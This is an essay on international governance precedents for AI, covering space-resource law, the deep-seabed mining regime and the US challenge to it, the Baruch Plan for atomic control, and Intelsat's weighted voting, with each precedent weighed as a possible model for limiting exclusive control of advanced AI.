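A state is normally responsible for what its private citizens do abroad only if it directed them, adopted their conduct as its own, or failed in some duty to prevent it. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty removes these conditions, so the state is responsible for a company's activity in space as if a government agency had carried it out. The "appropriate" state must authorise and supervise the company. The article was a compromise between the Soviet Union, which wanted to reserve space for governments, and the United States, which wanted to let companies in.

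The system can work at small scale. In January 2018 the American start-up Swarm Technologies put four tiny satellites into orbit on an Indian rocket, although the US communications regulator had refused permission because they might be too small to track. The regulator fined Swarm $900,000, even though the launch took place in another country. Article VI is supposed to make states supervise their own companies in this way.

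Supervision is less reliable when the state wants what the company wants. The regulator had no interest in seeing Swarm's satellites fly, but a government that has passed a law to attract space miners wants their business. The treaty also does not define which state is the "appropriate" one to supervise a company. 80,000 Hours notes that Luxembourg designed its framework to attract foreign companies, and that the Emirates' law covers firms with only a subsidiary there. A company could therefore look for a lenient supervisor, as shipowners do when they register under flags of convenience. Barentine and Venkatesan think the United States is already giving way to commercial operators on its duties under Article VI.

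Article VI also does not change what the prohibition covers. A state may authorise extraction if it is lawful, but if it amounts to appropriation, the state has broken the treaty through its company. Other states may then complain, but the treaty has no court or other way to settle the dispute definitively. An AI rule on this pattern would depend on the United States to restrain Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which it might see as national assets.

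### Sixty years without a claim

Twelve people have walked on the Moon, and none of them claimed it (Open Lunar Foundation, *The Moon*). The Outer Space Treaty has 118 parties. In September 2026 President Trump posted a photograph of the Moon on social media with the words "The Moon is Ours". *Trump claims the US owns the moon* (Milovanovic, 2026) describes the post as a violation of the treaty, and *From ‘The Moon is ours’ to ‘Hormuz is American territory’* (Open Magazine, 2026) lists it with other territorial remarks from the same year. The post is unlikely to count as a formal claim, particularly since American law expressly disclaims sovereignty, but it does suggest that the norm constrains political language less than it used to.

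It is less clear how much the treaty contributed to the absence of claims in space. Putting a kilogram into orbit on the Space Shuttle cost roughly $50,000, according to 80,000 Hours, and bringing anything back from the Moon would have cost far more. The Australian Institute of International Affairs attributes the lack of space mining in the 1990s and 2000s to economic and technical reasons. A state that claimed a lunar crater in 1985 would have provoked a diplomatic dispute over land it could not use.

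Decades without claims are weak evidence that the treaty restrains states, because states had nothing to gain from making claims. Suppose someone starts out 50% confident that the treaty restrains states at all. If it does, the chance of seeing no claims might be 99%. If it doesn't, the chance might still be 95%. Seeing no claims should then raise that person's confidence to only 51%. If claims had been profitable, the chance of seeing none might have been 90% with an effective treaty and only 20% with an ineffective one. The same absence of claims would then raise confidence to about 82%. These percentages are invented, but almost any plausible ones give a similar contrast.

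But profit is not the only motive for claiming territory. Governments claimed much of Antarctica with no clear prospect of earning anything from it, and the Moon race was about prestige from the start. In 1969 Congress declared that the American flag on the Moon was "not to be construed as a declaration of national appropriation". In an earlier century, a government that won such a race would probably have claimed the land. The treaty, or the attitude behind it, seems to have made such claims disreputable.

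The ban has therefore held up reasonably well against symbolic claims, but it has barely been tested by profitable ones. That may change soon. The cost of launching a kilogram to orbit has fallen below $1,500 on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy, and the company aims for about $10 with later rockets. NASA plans a Moon base by 2030. Michelle Hanlon, a space lawyer at the University of Mississippi, told a Harvard symposium in October 2026 that the United States and China are in "a race to the starting line" and that the treaty is too vague to settle disputes over lunar territory (*Space Law Expert Calls 1967 Treaty Too Vague for Modern Moon Race*, The Harvard Crimson, 2026).

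### An industrial boom as the first real test

Some writers on AI envisage a much harder test of the ban than a lunar base. Tom Davidson accepted that other countries could eventually catch up with a leader that had outgrown them, unless the leader had already taken the solar system's resources. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, the philosopher William MacAskill points out that the Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. A country or company with a temporary lead in AI could use automated industry to seize resources in the solar system and turn that lead into permanent material superiority, without attacking anyone.

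The size of the advantage depends on how fast the industry can copy itself. If robots and solar collectors in space doubled in number every six months, a country that started two years before its rival would have 16 times as many by the time the rival started from the same base. If doubling took ten years, the same head start would give it only about 15% more. The ratio would stay the same as both sides grew, but the leader would reach every good site first, and much of what it took there would arguably be lawful under existing rules. MacAskill describes the current US stance on private extraction as very permissive, and notes that lawyers cannot say which private uses would violate the Outer Space Treaty.

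This worry applies only if AI brings about very rapid industrial growth, that growth then moves off the planet, and no one has already gained decisive dominance on Earth. A country that already dominated everyone else could ignore space law along with other law. None of this is certain, and MacAskill says the people who would have to negotiate new rules presumably regard very rapid expansion into space within 10 to 30 years as vanishingly unlikely.

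He suggests using their scepticism to secure "if… then" agreements, which would take effect only once the world crossed a stated threshold. Possible thresholds include the start of an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves AI, and the growth of the space economy to 1% of the size of the Earth's. A government that thinks neither will happen would expect to give up nothing by agreeing, and a company that wants to mine a few tonnes of lunar ice could still do so before the threshold was crossed. He also suggests other restrictions, such as requiring multilateral approval before anyone claims or uses space resources.

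80,000 Hours suggests that governments might readily concede gains in the distant future as a sign of goodwill, because they discount them heavily, although it admits that this is not obviously true in practice. The Moon Agreement is a discouraging example. It also had a trigger, set for when exploitation was about to become feasible, and the major space powers still declined to join. However, the trigger only started negotiations over a regime that nobody had designed, so governments could not know what they were accepting. An agreement that spelled out the eventual rule might do better, or it might show each government more clearly what it stood to lose.

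The triggers need careful definition. World output is over $110 trillion a year, so 1% is more than $1.1 trillion. 80,000 Hours puts the space industry at just over $300 billion and cites a Morgan Stanley forecast of more than $1 trillion by 2040. Most of that money comes from satellites that serve customers on the ground. Growth in broadband and navigation could bring the world near the threshold before anybody mined an asteroid, unless the agreement counted only industry that uses materials from space.

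It would be harder still to certify that an intelligence explosion had begun. Even METR, with access to Anthropic's internal data, could only roughly estimate the speed-up at that one company. Governments would have more at stake and less information, so they would have good reason to disagree about whether it had happened.

Governments might also have little time to act once the threshold was reached. An economy that starts at 1% of the size of Earth's would need a little under seven doublings to match it, if Earth's didn't grow. With a doubling time of ten years, that would take 66 years, which leaves ample time to negotiate. With a doubling time of six months it would take a little over three years, and with one month, less than seven months. The UN's working group has already spent longer than that on non-binding principles. Governments would therefore need to agree on the rule's limits,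 inspectors and penalties before the threshold was reached, when most of them still thought they would never need the rule.

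## What happened when the deep seabed became worth mining?

Governments agreed on limits, an institution and payments for the deep seabed before anyone could exploit its minerals. The ocean floor holds polymetallic nodules, potato-sized lumps of rock that contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) dates their discovery to the voyage of HMS Challenger in 1873. The main deposits lie in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, in the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico, outside every country's jurisdiction. Nobody has mined them commercially, but demand for battery metals has revived interest, and one company has asked the United States for a permit to start without the international regulator's consent.

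### Pardo's proposal

On 1 November 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, told a General Assembly committee that nodules on the Pacific floor held an estimated 150,000 years' supply of nickel and 200,000 years' supply of cobalt at the 1960 rate of consumption. He based these estimates on the work of the mining engineer John Mero. A 1958 treaty gave coastal states rights to the seabed as far out as the depth of the water allowed exploitation, so they could have extended their claims as mining technology improved. Pardo feared a scramble that the technically advanced countries would win. He proposed a treaty to reserve the deep seabed for mankind and an agency to manage it. He expected the agency to take in about $6 billion a year by 1975, to be used mainly for the benefit of poor countries.

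In 1969 the General Assembly called on states and companies to leave the seabed's resources alone until an international regime existed. That resolution passed by 62 votes to 28, with 28 abstentions, and both the United States and the Soviet Union opposed it. A year later Resolution 2749, the declaration of common heritage, passed by 108 votes to none, with 14 abstentions, and the United States voted in favour. It prohibited any rights incompatible with "the international regime to be established", which nobody had yet designed. The American government had rejected an immediate halt to mining, but it endorsed a principle whose content was still open.

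### How the 1982 system was meant to work

Part XI of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea set the rules for mining. A consortium that has found a promising field of nodules first needs a member state to sponsor it and take responsibility for supervising it. It then applies to the International Seabed Authority for an area large enough for two mines, divides the area into two parts of equal estimated value, and hands over its survey data for both. The Authority reserves one part and gives the consortium a contract for the other. The consortium has good reason to divide the area fairly, because it doesn't know which part it will get.

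The reserved areas were for developing countries and for the Enterprise, a mining company that the Authority would run on behalf of mankind. Member states were to finance the Enterprise's first mine, half through interest-free loans and half by guaranteeing its commercial borrowing. If the Enterprise could not buy suitable machinery on the open market, contractors had to make their own technology available to it on fair commercial terms.

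The convention also charged contractors an application fee of $500,000, an annual fee of $1 million, and further fees once production began. Under one of the two payment options, the Authority could take up to 70% of the most profitable slice of the proceeds from mining. To protect countries that mined the same metals on land, the convention capped seabed nickel production for a period and tied the cap to growth in world demand.

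This scheme was much more ambitious than the space treaty. Nobody could mine without a contract from the Authority, which would also compete with miners, lease them sites and tax them.

### Why the United States refused

The convention's negotiators adopted it in April 1982 by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States, Israel, Turkey and Venezuela voted against it. President Reagan announced in July that he would not sign, although he accepted most of the convention outside Part XI. He objected to compulsory transfer of private technology, to limits on production, and to a voting system that gave the United States less influence than its economic interests warranted. A review conference could also adopt amendments that would bind the United States without its approval.

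Some of these objections had merit. A company that had spent years prospecting would have had to give half of its finds, and access to its equipment, to a government-funded competitor. Others came closer to rejecting the principle itself, because any body that manages a resource for mankind will sometimes outvote the country best able to exploit it.

Congress had already prepared an alternative in the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980, which lets the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) issue licences to explore the international seabed and permits to mine it commercially. The act disclaims any American sovereignty over the seabed or ownership of it. It treats mining as a freedom of the high seas and regulates only the American citizens and companies that exercise it. A licence excludes other Americans from the site, along with companies from countries that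 agree to recognise American licences.

Congress meant the act to be temporary. Its preamble records that the United States voted for common heritage in 1970 and had expected a treaty to define the term. The act also provided for benefit sharing, with a tax of about 0.75% of the value of the metals paid into a fund for payments under a future treaty. The tax was to lapse after ten years if the United States had not joined such a treaty, and it lapsed before anyone had mined anything.

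Other industrial states passed similar laws: West Germany in 1980, Britain and France in 1981, Japan and the Soviet Union in 1982, and Italy in 1985. In 1984 eight Western countries, including the United States, agreed not to license overlapping sites, and NOAA issued four exploration licences. By the mid-1980s the seabed had two legal systems, one supported by nearly all the world's governments and the other by most of the companies that could mine.

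### What the 1994 agreement gave up

By 1993 the convention was about to come into force with almost no industrialized members. The Authority would have had few states able to fund it and hardly any companies to license. Metal prices had also fallen, which made seabed mining look distant and compromise easier. In July 1994 governments adopted an agreement that formally implements Part XI but overrides it wherever the two conflict.

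| Matter | Part XI in 1982 | After the 1994 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | Members lend or guarantee the money for its first mine | Members need not fund it; it must begin with joint ventures |
| Technology | Contractors must supply it on request | The Enterprise buys it on the open market or gets it through joint ventures |
| Production | A ceiling tied to demand for nickel | No ceiling; international trade rules apply |
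| Payments | Detailed rates in the convention | The Authority sets rates similar to those for mining on land |
| Amendments | Three-quarters of members could bind the rest after a review | No such power |
| Council votes | No separate veto for industrial states on most matters | Groups of major consumers or investors can block most decisions |

The agreement also set aside a seat on the Authority's 36-member Council for the state that had the largest economy when the convention came into force. That was the United States, which would get the seat if it joined.

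The ban on claims survived, as did the reserved areas, the Authority's sole power to issue contracts, and the duty to share benefits. Each member's share will probably be small. If a mine sold $1 billion of metal a year and paid a 5% royalty, 170 members sharing it equally would each receive less than $300,000 a year. The Enterprise still has no mine and only an interim director-general.

The compromise won over most industrial states. Germany, Japan, France and Britain all joined within about three years. The Authority now has more than 170 members, though Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that 49 of them are at least two years behind with their contributions. President Clinton signed the agreement in 1994 and sent it to the Senate with the convention, but the Senate has never voted on it. American opponents of the convention still disliked paying royalties to an international body. The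 United States therefore remained outside, even though the other members had made their largest concessions for it and given up most of the provisions that Reagan rejected.

### Nauru and the two-year rule

The Metals Company, a Canadian firm that wants to be the first to mine nodules, holds exploration rights through two subsidiaries. Nauru, a Pacific island state of about 12,000 people that now calls itself Naoero, sponsors Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), which has had a contract with the Authority since July 2011. Tonga sponsors Tonga Offshore Mining. Both subsidiaries explore areas that the Authority had reserved for developing countries. The sponsors may receive fees and royalties, but The Metals Company, based in Vancouver, decides what happens in those areas. The reservation formally included poorer countries but gave them little control. Any scheme that reserved part of an AI system's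 capacity for countries that cannot run it themselves would carry the same risk.

Exploration contracts do not permit commercial mining. The Authority needs exploitation regulations for that, and its mining code still lacks them. The 1994 agreement includes a rule to prevent endless delay. If a member state says that one of its companies intends to apply to mine, the Council has two years to finish the regulations. If it misses the deadline and an application is pending, it must "consider and provisionally approve" the plan anyway. Nauru triggered this rule in mid-2021.

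The July 2023 deadline passed without regulations, as did a later target of 2025. Governments disagreed about whether the rule would oblige the Council to approve an application or only to consider it. They never had to decide, because NORI did not submit an application. According to The Maritime Executive's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* (2026), no company has yet applied to the Authority for permission to mine.

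In July 2026 the Council was working on the third version of a consolidated draft. Its March session had left several matters unsettled, including test mining, confidentiality, and how far a parent company should be liable for its subsidiary. Earth Negotiations Bulletin counts 46 countries that want a moratorium or precautionary pause until scientists know more about deep-sea ecosystems. Because the Council can adopt regulations only by consensus, a country that wants no mining can get its way if the negotiations never end.

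There are good environmental reasons for caution, but delay also harms the system. The Authority's technical commission found that many contractors had spent far less on exploration than projected, and the contractors blamed the lack of exploitation rules. An analyst quoted by S&P Global (2025) warned that each meeting without a code would lead more companies to look to the American system.

### The American route

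During a meeting of the Authority's Council in Jamaica in March 2025, The Metals Company announced that it would seek permission under the 1980 US act. Its chief executive, Gerard Barron, said the company knew enough to manage the environmental risks, Grist reported. In April, President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to speed up seabed mining in both American and international waters. Cusick and Northey (2025), in *Trump's seabed mining bid throws NOAA into uncharted waters*, described the law involved as largely untested.

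The company's American subsidiary, The Metals Company USA, applied to NOAA later that year for exploration licences and a commercial recovery permit. NOAA has since certified an exploration application, a step that precedes a decision on the licence. In November 2026 the company said it expected NOAA to decide on both the licence and the permit by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). No decision was public by 5 December.

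Other companies have followed. Mongabay's *US deep-sea mining claims in Pacific's high seas now rival the area* (2026) added up the parts of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone for which companies hold or are seeking American rights. The total is about half the area that the Authority has designated for mining there, which is less than "rival" suggests. But most of the American applications date from the past year and a half, while the Authority has been issuing exploration contracts for 25 years. The total also combines applications with granted rights, so it is a better measure of how much area companies want than of how much they control.

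Some of the American claims overlap with each other, with the Authority's existing contracts, or with its reserved areas. The overlap with reserved areas alone covers about 80,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Austria. The African Group, China and Russia raised this at the Council in July. Eden Charles, the Enterprise's interim director-general, said that Pardo would be turning in his grave if miners compromised those areas.

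On 30 September two conservation groups sued NOAA in an American court over its certification of The Metals Company USA's application. *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026), by the Center for Biological Diversity, one of the plaintiffs, says that NOAA failed to release studies of the likely effects and information on whether the company qualified for a licence. The case concerns public participation under the 1980 act, so a victory for the groups would probably delay a licence without deciding whether the United States may issue one for the international seabed.

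The United States is also leasing seabed in its own waters, which doesn't break the ban on appropriation because common heritage begins only where national jurisdiction ends. On 19 November it auctioned two leases off American Samoa, covering about 127,500 square kilometres. Tomassoni's *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* (2026) reports a bid of $6 million from a private company, or about 19 cents an acre. Seas At Risk's *US moves ahead with first deep-sea mining leases* (2026) notes that the leases allow surveys but not yet commercial mining. Days before the auction, a federal court ruled that the government had not properly assessed the effects on endangered species, and another ruling in late November found a similar fault in plans for a sale off the Mariana Islands.

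### Does the rule bind a state that never joined?

The United States maintains that it does not need the Authority's permission because it has not joined the convention, and a treaty binds only the states that accept it. Older customary law lets every country use the high seas, and on the American view this freedom covers collecting nodules much as it covers fishing. The 1980 act disclaims sovereignty and ownership, so the United States can also argue that its licences do not appropriate the seabed.

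At the Council's July 2026 meeting, the United States, which attends as an observer, said it had so far only announced that it had received applications and had not approved any. It said its regulations had strong environmental and transparency standards and invited other countries to comment.

Leticia Carvalho, the Authority's secretary-general, had rejected the American position as soon as the company announced its plan, calling any unilateral action on deep-sea mining a violation of international law. France, Spain and others made the same argument in July. They rely partly on custom, a general practice that states accept as law and that can bind a country even if it has not joined a treaty. No country voted against common heritage in 1970, and nearly all countries have since joined the convention. The convention's ban on claims covers every state, including those that have not joined.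 The United States has also signed the 1994 agreement, and a state that has signed a treaty is supposed to avoid defeating its purpose while ratification is pending.

The reply is persuasive on sovereignty, and the United States accepts that part in its own statute. It is less persuasive on whether customary law also gives the Authority the sole power to license mining. Several of the countries that now defend this power issued their own licences in the 1980s. A country that consistently objects while a customary rule is forming is usually not bound by it. The United States has a fair case that it did so for Part XI's institutions, but a much weaker one for the ban on claims.

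The comparison with fishing also creates a problem for the company. Nodules grow by a few millimetres in a million years, and a mine needs years of undisturbed use of one site to repay its cost. If mining is a freedom of the high seas, a Chinese ship has the same freedom to mine that site. An American licence cannot exclude that ship, just as the 2015 space mining law cannot bind a foreign company. If the United States tried to make its licence exclusive against everyone, it would be much closer to claiming the seabed. A contract from the Authority offers the company a right that more than 170 members have agreed to respect.

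No court is likely to settle this soon. The United States has not accepted the jurisdiction of the convention's tribunal. The Authority could ask the tribunal's Seabed Disputes Chamber for an advisory opinion, and in July its members discussed doing so. The opinion would carry legal weight but would not be binding.

### The sanctions available

The Authority has no ships to stop a miner and cannot fine a non-member, but the convention's members have several ways to make unilateral mining less attractive.

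| Sanction | How it would work | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to recognise title | Members treat the minerals as having no lawful owner and keep them out of their markets | None; nobody has minerals to sell |
| Pressure on sponsoring states | Members hold Nauru or Tonga to its duty to supervise its contractor | Mild; the Council has urged sponsors to report non-compliance and their response |
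| Publicity | The secretary-general names underperforming contractors in an annual report | In use for contractors generally |
| Fines on contractors | The Authority penalises a breach of contract | None |
| Suspending or ending contracts | The Authority acts after warnings for serious, persistent and wilful breaches | None |
| Refusing to extend contracts | The Council finds that a contractor does not meet the conditions | None; the Council extended NORI's contract |

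Refusal to recognise title to the nodules could do The Metals Company the most damage, because it needs partners in countries that belong to the convention. Its offshore contractor, Allseas, is based in Switzerland, and The Metals Company has tested smelting nodules with a company in Japan. If both governments barred their companies from working with it, it would have to find another ship operator and build or hire a smelter elsewhere, probably in the United States. If Japan admitted the nodules as ordinary cargo, refusal by countries with no smelters would matter little. An AI developer would be less exposed to this sanction, because it could run its system in its own data centres and sell only the resulting services or products, whose origin customs officers could not see.

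Sponsors have a financial reason to resist pressure. Greenpeace International says that NORI will pay the government of Nauru if The Metals Company USA mines under American law. Nauru would then earn money from the American route as well as the international one. Its ambassador told the Council that Nauru wanted to protect its role as a sponsor and keep seabed governance "fair, transparent and workable", the Pacific news agency PINA reports. A sponsor can be liable for damage if it fails to supervise its contractor properly, but this is a weak deterrent when a different subsidiary would do the mining with a different government's permission.

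The same corporate structure protects the company's existing contracts, because the Authority has a contract with NORI but none with The Metals Company USA. In July 2025 the Council asked its technical commission to investigate whether contractors were breaking their obligations by supporting unilateral mining. A year later, Greenpeace told the Council that the American subsidiary's applications drew on data NORI had collected under its contract. If so, exclusive access under the common heritage system helped the company prepare to mine outside that system.

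NORI and Tonga Offshore Mining challenged the inquiry before the Seabed Disputes Chamber. On 18 July 2026 the Chamber unanimously ordered the Authority to respect due process in both the inquiry and the decision on extending NORI's contract (Transnational Dispute Management, *Nauru Ocean Resources Inc v International Seabed Authority*, 2026). The Chamber did not suspend the inquiry (Hong, *Before Exploitation Begins*, 2026), and it has not yet ruled on the merits. The companies had gained procedural protection from the convention's court while their parent company sought permission to mine outside the convention.

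Two days later the Council extended NORI's contract for five years (International Seabed Authority, 2026). Under the 1994 agreement, an extension "shall be approved" if a contractor has tried in good faith to carry out its plan but could not finish preparing to mine for reasons beyond its control, and the technical commission had found that NORI met these criteria. Refusing in the middle of an unfinished inquiry, two days after the Chamber's order, would have invited another lawsuit, which the Authority might well have lost. The decision looks like surrender, and Greenpeace had warned that companies would read it as permission, but France, Germany and several other members stated that the extension did not limit what the Authority could do if the inquiry went against the company.

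The Council has given the commission until the end of its mid-2027 session to clarify the inquiry or supply the relevant information to the companies. Even if the commission then finds a serious breach, the Authority must normally let a contractor exhaust its legal remedies before a penalty takes effect. NOAA's decision on the American permit is due much sooner.

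## Have states ever shared control of a technology they built?

A bomb factory or a satellite network has a builder, unlike the seabed or the Moon, so a rule against exclusive control would require the builder to give something up. The United States has twice offered to share control of an important new technology. In 1946 it proposed to hand its atomic plants, and eventually its bombs, to an international authority, but the negotiations failed. In 1964 it agreed to share a satellite network with its allies, although it could have built one alone, and the arrangement lasted until 2001.

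### An authority that would own the uranium

In January 1946 the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission to find ways of keeping atomic energy peaceful. The United States, the only country with the bomb, needed a proposal for the commission. A State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants to draft one, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and the chairman, David Lilienthal. They wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

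The consultants first considered banning atomic weapons and sending inspectors to check compliance. They unanimously rejected this as a sole safeguard because producing atomic power and building a bomb involve largely the same steps, so an inspector would have to judge what a government meant to do with a lawful plant. They cited an estimate that a single uranium enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors. They also thought that inspectors who did no research would fall behind, and could not look for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of.

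*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, excerpted by Atomic Archive, proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would run the dangerous stages of production itself. The Authority would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium, do all the mining and refining, operate the plants that could make bomb material, and carry out any research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could run research reactors, and later power stations, under licence. The Authority would lease them "denatured" fuel, which the report wrongly treated as unusable in a bomb.

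Letting only the Authority mine uranium would have made cheating easier to spot, because any other uranium mine would have been illegal, whatever its owner intended. The consultants could rely on controlling uranium because it was the only natural material that could sustain a chain reaction, so a government without any could not make a bomb.

Once the plan was in full operation, no nation would own atomic weapons, bomb material, ore or the plants that produced them. The plan would therefore have banned both national title and exclusive control. Its sponsor, the United States, would have had to give up much more than any state did under the seabed rule, because it had working plants in Tennessee and Washington state. The Authority would spread its plants among countries in a "strategic balance". A government could still seize the plants on its own soil, but other governments would see it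 happen and could take over the plants on theirs.

### What Baruch changed and what the Soviet Union offered

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American plan. Baruch kept the Authority but left more of the mining and refining to private companies and added penalties for violations. In his speech to the Commission on 14 June 1946 (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946), he demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" and insisted that no country could use its veto in the UN Security Council to escape it. He argued that a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, so there would be no time for a long debate.

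The veto became the main point of dispute, but it probably had little strategic value. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) points out that the only real sanction against a great power was the threat of war. Other governments could choose whether to go to war regardless of how the Council voted. The Soviet Union still had reason to care about the veto, because the United States and its allies had a comfortable majority at the UN. Without the veto, that majority could have declared the Soviet Union a criminal and authorised an attack on it.

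On 19 June the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty to ban the production and use of atomic weapons. Governments would destroy their bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect and punish violations under their own laws. The veto would remain. Gromyko told a private meeting in July that the United States greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, according to N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*.

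The Soviet position later softened a little. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, but within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947) records Gromyko's argument that a full system of control would take time and that the ban should not wait for it. He added that governments had already agreed to prohibit poison gas, so they could do the same for atomic weapons. This was not very reassuring, because the gas agreement prohibited use in war but not stockpiling.

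At the end of December 1946, ten members of the Commission voted for a report that included Baruch's proposals, none voted against it, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Commission could only make recommendations to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block them. OSTI's *International Control*, a US Energy Department history, says the plan had no real chance of adoption by early 1947, although token debate continued into 1948. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

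### Who gives up control first?

Both governments said they wanted a world without atomic weapons, but each proposed an order of steps that would protect it if the other backed out halfway.

| | American order | Soviet order |
|---|---|---|
| First step | The Authority surveys uranium everywhere, including in the Soviet Union | All countries ban atomic weapons and destroy their bombs |
| Last step | The United States stops making bombs and disposes of its stockpile | Governments complete a detailed system of control |
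| American position if the deal collapses halfway | Has bombs, plants and a map of Soviet uranium | Has no bombs, but still has the plants and skills to make more |
| Soviet position if the deal collapses halfway | Has learned some American science, but has revealed its resources | Has a secret bomb programme and a much larger army in Europe |

The Americans were open about this. The consultants assured readers in their chapter on the transition (reproduced by Atomic Archive) that the United States would be "in a favorable position" if the plan broke down at any point. Acheson's committee added in a covering letter that the United States would not have to stop making bombs when the Authority opened. Under Baruch's version, the United States would eliminate its stockpile only once the Authority could ensure that no other state could build a bomb, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005).

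Henry Wallace, Truman's own commerce secretary, wrote in 1946 that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. He complained that the United States was asking it to give up both, and would only then decide whether to continue negotiating.

The American plan required the United States to reveal, early on, some secret science that it could not take back, because other governments could not assess the plan without it. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might save up to a year for a country that would otherwise need five years to build a bomb.

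Trading in smaller steps would still have put the Soviet Union at a disadvantage. The United States could, for example, have given up one bomb for every tenth of Soviet territory that the Authority surveyed. Each bomb mattered, because the United States had only 13 at the end of 1947, but it could have replaced them for as long as its own plants kept running. A survey that found the main Soviet plants would have destroyed most of the value of Soviet secrecy at once and permanently. That secrecy also protected the Soviet plants from attack, and several American generals favoured striking before the Soviet Union had a bomb.

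American officials had seen the difficulty but had not agreed on an answer. In November 1945, Vannevar Bush, the government's chief wartime science administrator, proposed a strict series of stages, with the United States giving up its weapons at the end. The State Department's version a month later allowed a new stage to begin before the previous one was complete. The Acheson–Lilienthal consultants acknowledged that timing might decide whether other countries accepted the plan, but they left the timing to the negotiators. The Commission did not settle it either, and a later study for the US Congress describes the Commission's treatment of the transition as inconclusive.

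An AI developer would face a similar problem with its weights. If it gave them to an international body, it could not take them back. Weights, unlike plutonium, can be in more than one place at once, so the other parties could not be sure that the developer had not kept a copy.

### Why historians think the plan failed

A fairer sequence would probably not have been enough to save the Baruch Plan. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that any one of several causes would have been sufficient to make it fail. One was Stalin, who in August 1945 had started a crash programme to build a bomb. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* draws on cables from his personal archive, which show that he followed the negotiations closely but do not show that he wanted them to succeed. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood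 Truman would not give up his.

The American government was also a doubtful partner. It was sending its soldiers home and relied on the bomb to deter a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. Most officials also thought they could stay ahead for many years. In 1948, a year before the first Soviet test, General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart beside an automobile. By the middle of 1946, Zaidi and Dafoe write, the administration had lost whatever hope it had of an agreement, and both it and the Soviet Union were negotiating for propaganda.

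Inspection was another obstacle. Inspections thorough enough to convince the Americans that the Soviet Union had no secret bomb programme would have shown them where to attack. Stalin also had political reasons to keep foreigners out of Soviet factories. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine a monitoring scheme that would have given the United States enough information without looking like a threat to the Soviet Union's existence.

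Neither government was very willing to share control in 1946, so the episode is a poor test of whether a leader and a willing rival could agree to do so. It does show that a leader can make a generous-sounding offer at little risk to itself by putting its own sacrifices last. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that a proposal that locks in one country's advantage will not look fair to its rivals.

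The nuclear agreement that did win wide support was the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which let five countries keep their bombs and asked the rest not to acquire any. Boudreaux and colleagues think the treaty became possible only after the two superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons. Like the freeze on Antarctic claims, it preserved what some countries already had. Each of the five still has exclusive control of its own weapons.

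### A satellite network with weighted votes

In the summer of 1960, AT&T, which carried almost all American international calls, told regulators it wanted to build a global satellite system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains why the US government disliked the idea. AT&T was working on satellites in medium orbits, which move across the sky and so need more satellites and expensive ground stations. Most of its traffic was with Europe, so it had little reason to serve poorer countries. The government wanted to reach those countries before they became communist, and it preferred geostationary satellites, which work with simpler ground stations.

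Congress created a private company, COMSAT, in 1962 to build a global communications satellite system with other nations. Telecommunications carriers received half its shares and the public bought the other half. The president appointed three of its fifteen directors. Two years later the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed interim agreements setting up the organisation that became Intelsat. They kept the negotiations out of the UN, partly because the United States feared that the Soviet Union would delay them there.

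Intelsat's members contributed capital and paid for the service. In return they received a share of the profits, free access to Intelsat's inventions and technical data, and the right to own their ground stations. They could also compete for contracts.

Each country's votes depended on how much it was likely to use the system, which the members estimated from telephone traffic. Domestic calls of more than 2,000 kilometres counted too, which helped the United States because of its calls to places like Hawaii and Puerto Rico. The United States started with 60.1% of the votes. Its share would fall as new members joined, but the agreements guaranteed it at least 50.5%.

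For fourteen kinds of important decision, the United States also needed other members with at least 12.5% of the votes. If every European member opposed a launch it wanted, the proposal would fail even with the support of Canada, Japan and Australia, which had 8.5% between them. After 60 days without agreement, however, the threshold for launches, budgets, contracts and the satellites themselves fell to 8.5%, so the support of those three countries would be enough. The Europeans could therefore delay such a decision, but could block it permanently only if one of the three sided with them. In practice the members made most decisions unanimously.

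Under these rules the United States could not make the most important decisions alone, so it did not have exclusive control, but the other members could not decide anything without it. COMSAT also managed the network and had ordered the first satellite before the interim agreements existed. The only rockets available to the members belonged to the US government.

### How the American share fell

The interim agreements obliged the United States to convene negotiations on permanent ones, which began in 1969. The members agreed on a text in May 1971, and it came into force in February 1973. These definitive agreements capped the American vote at 40%, regardless of the American share of traffic. They transferred management from COMSAT to Intelsat by 1979 and included an assembly in which each country had one vote.

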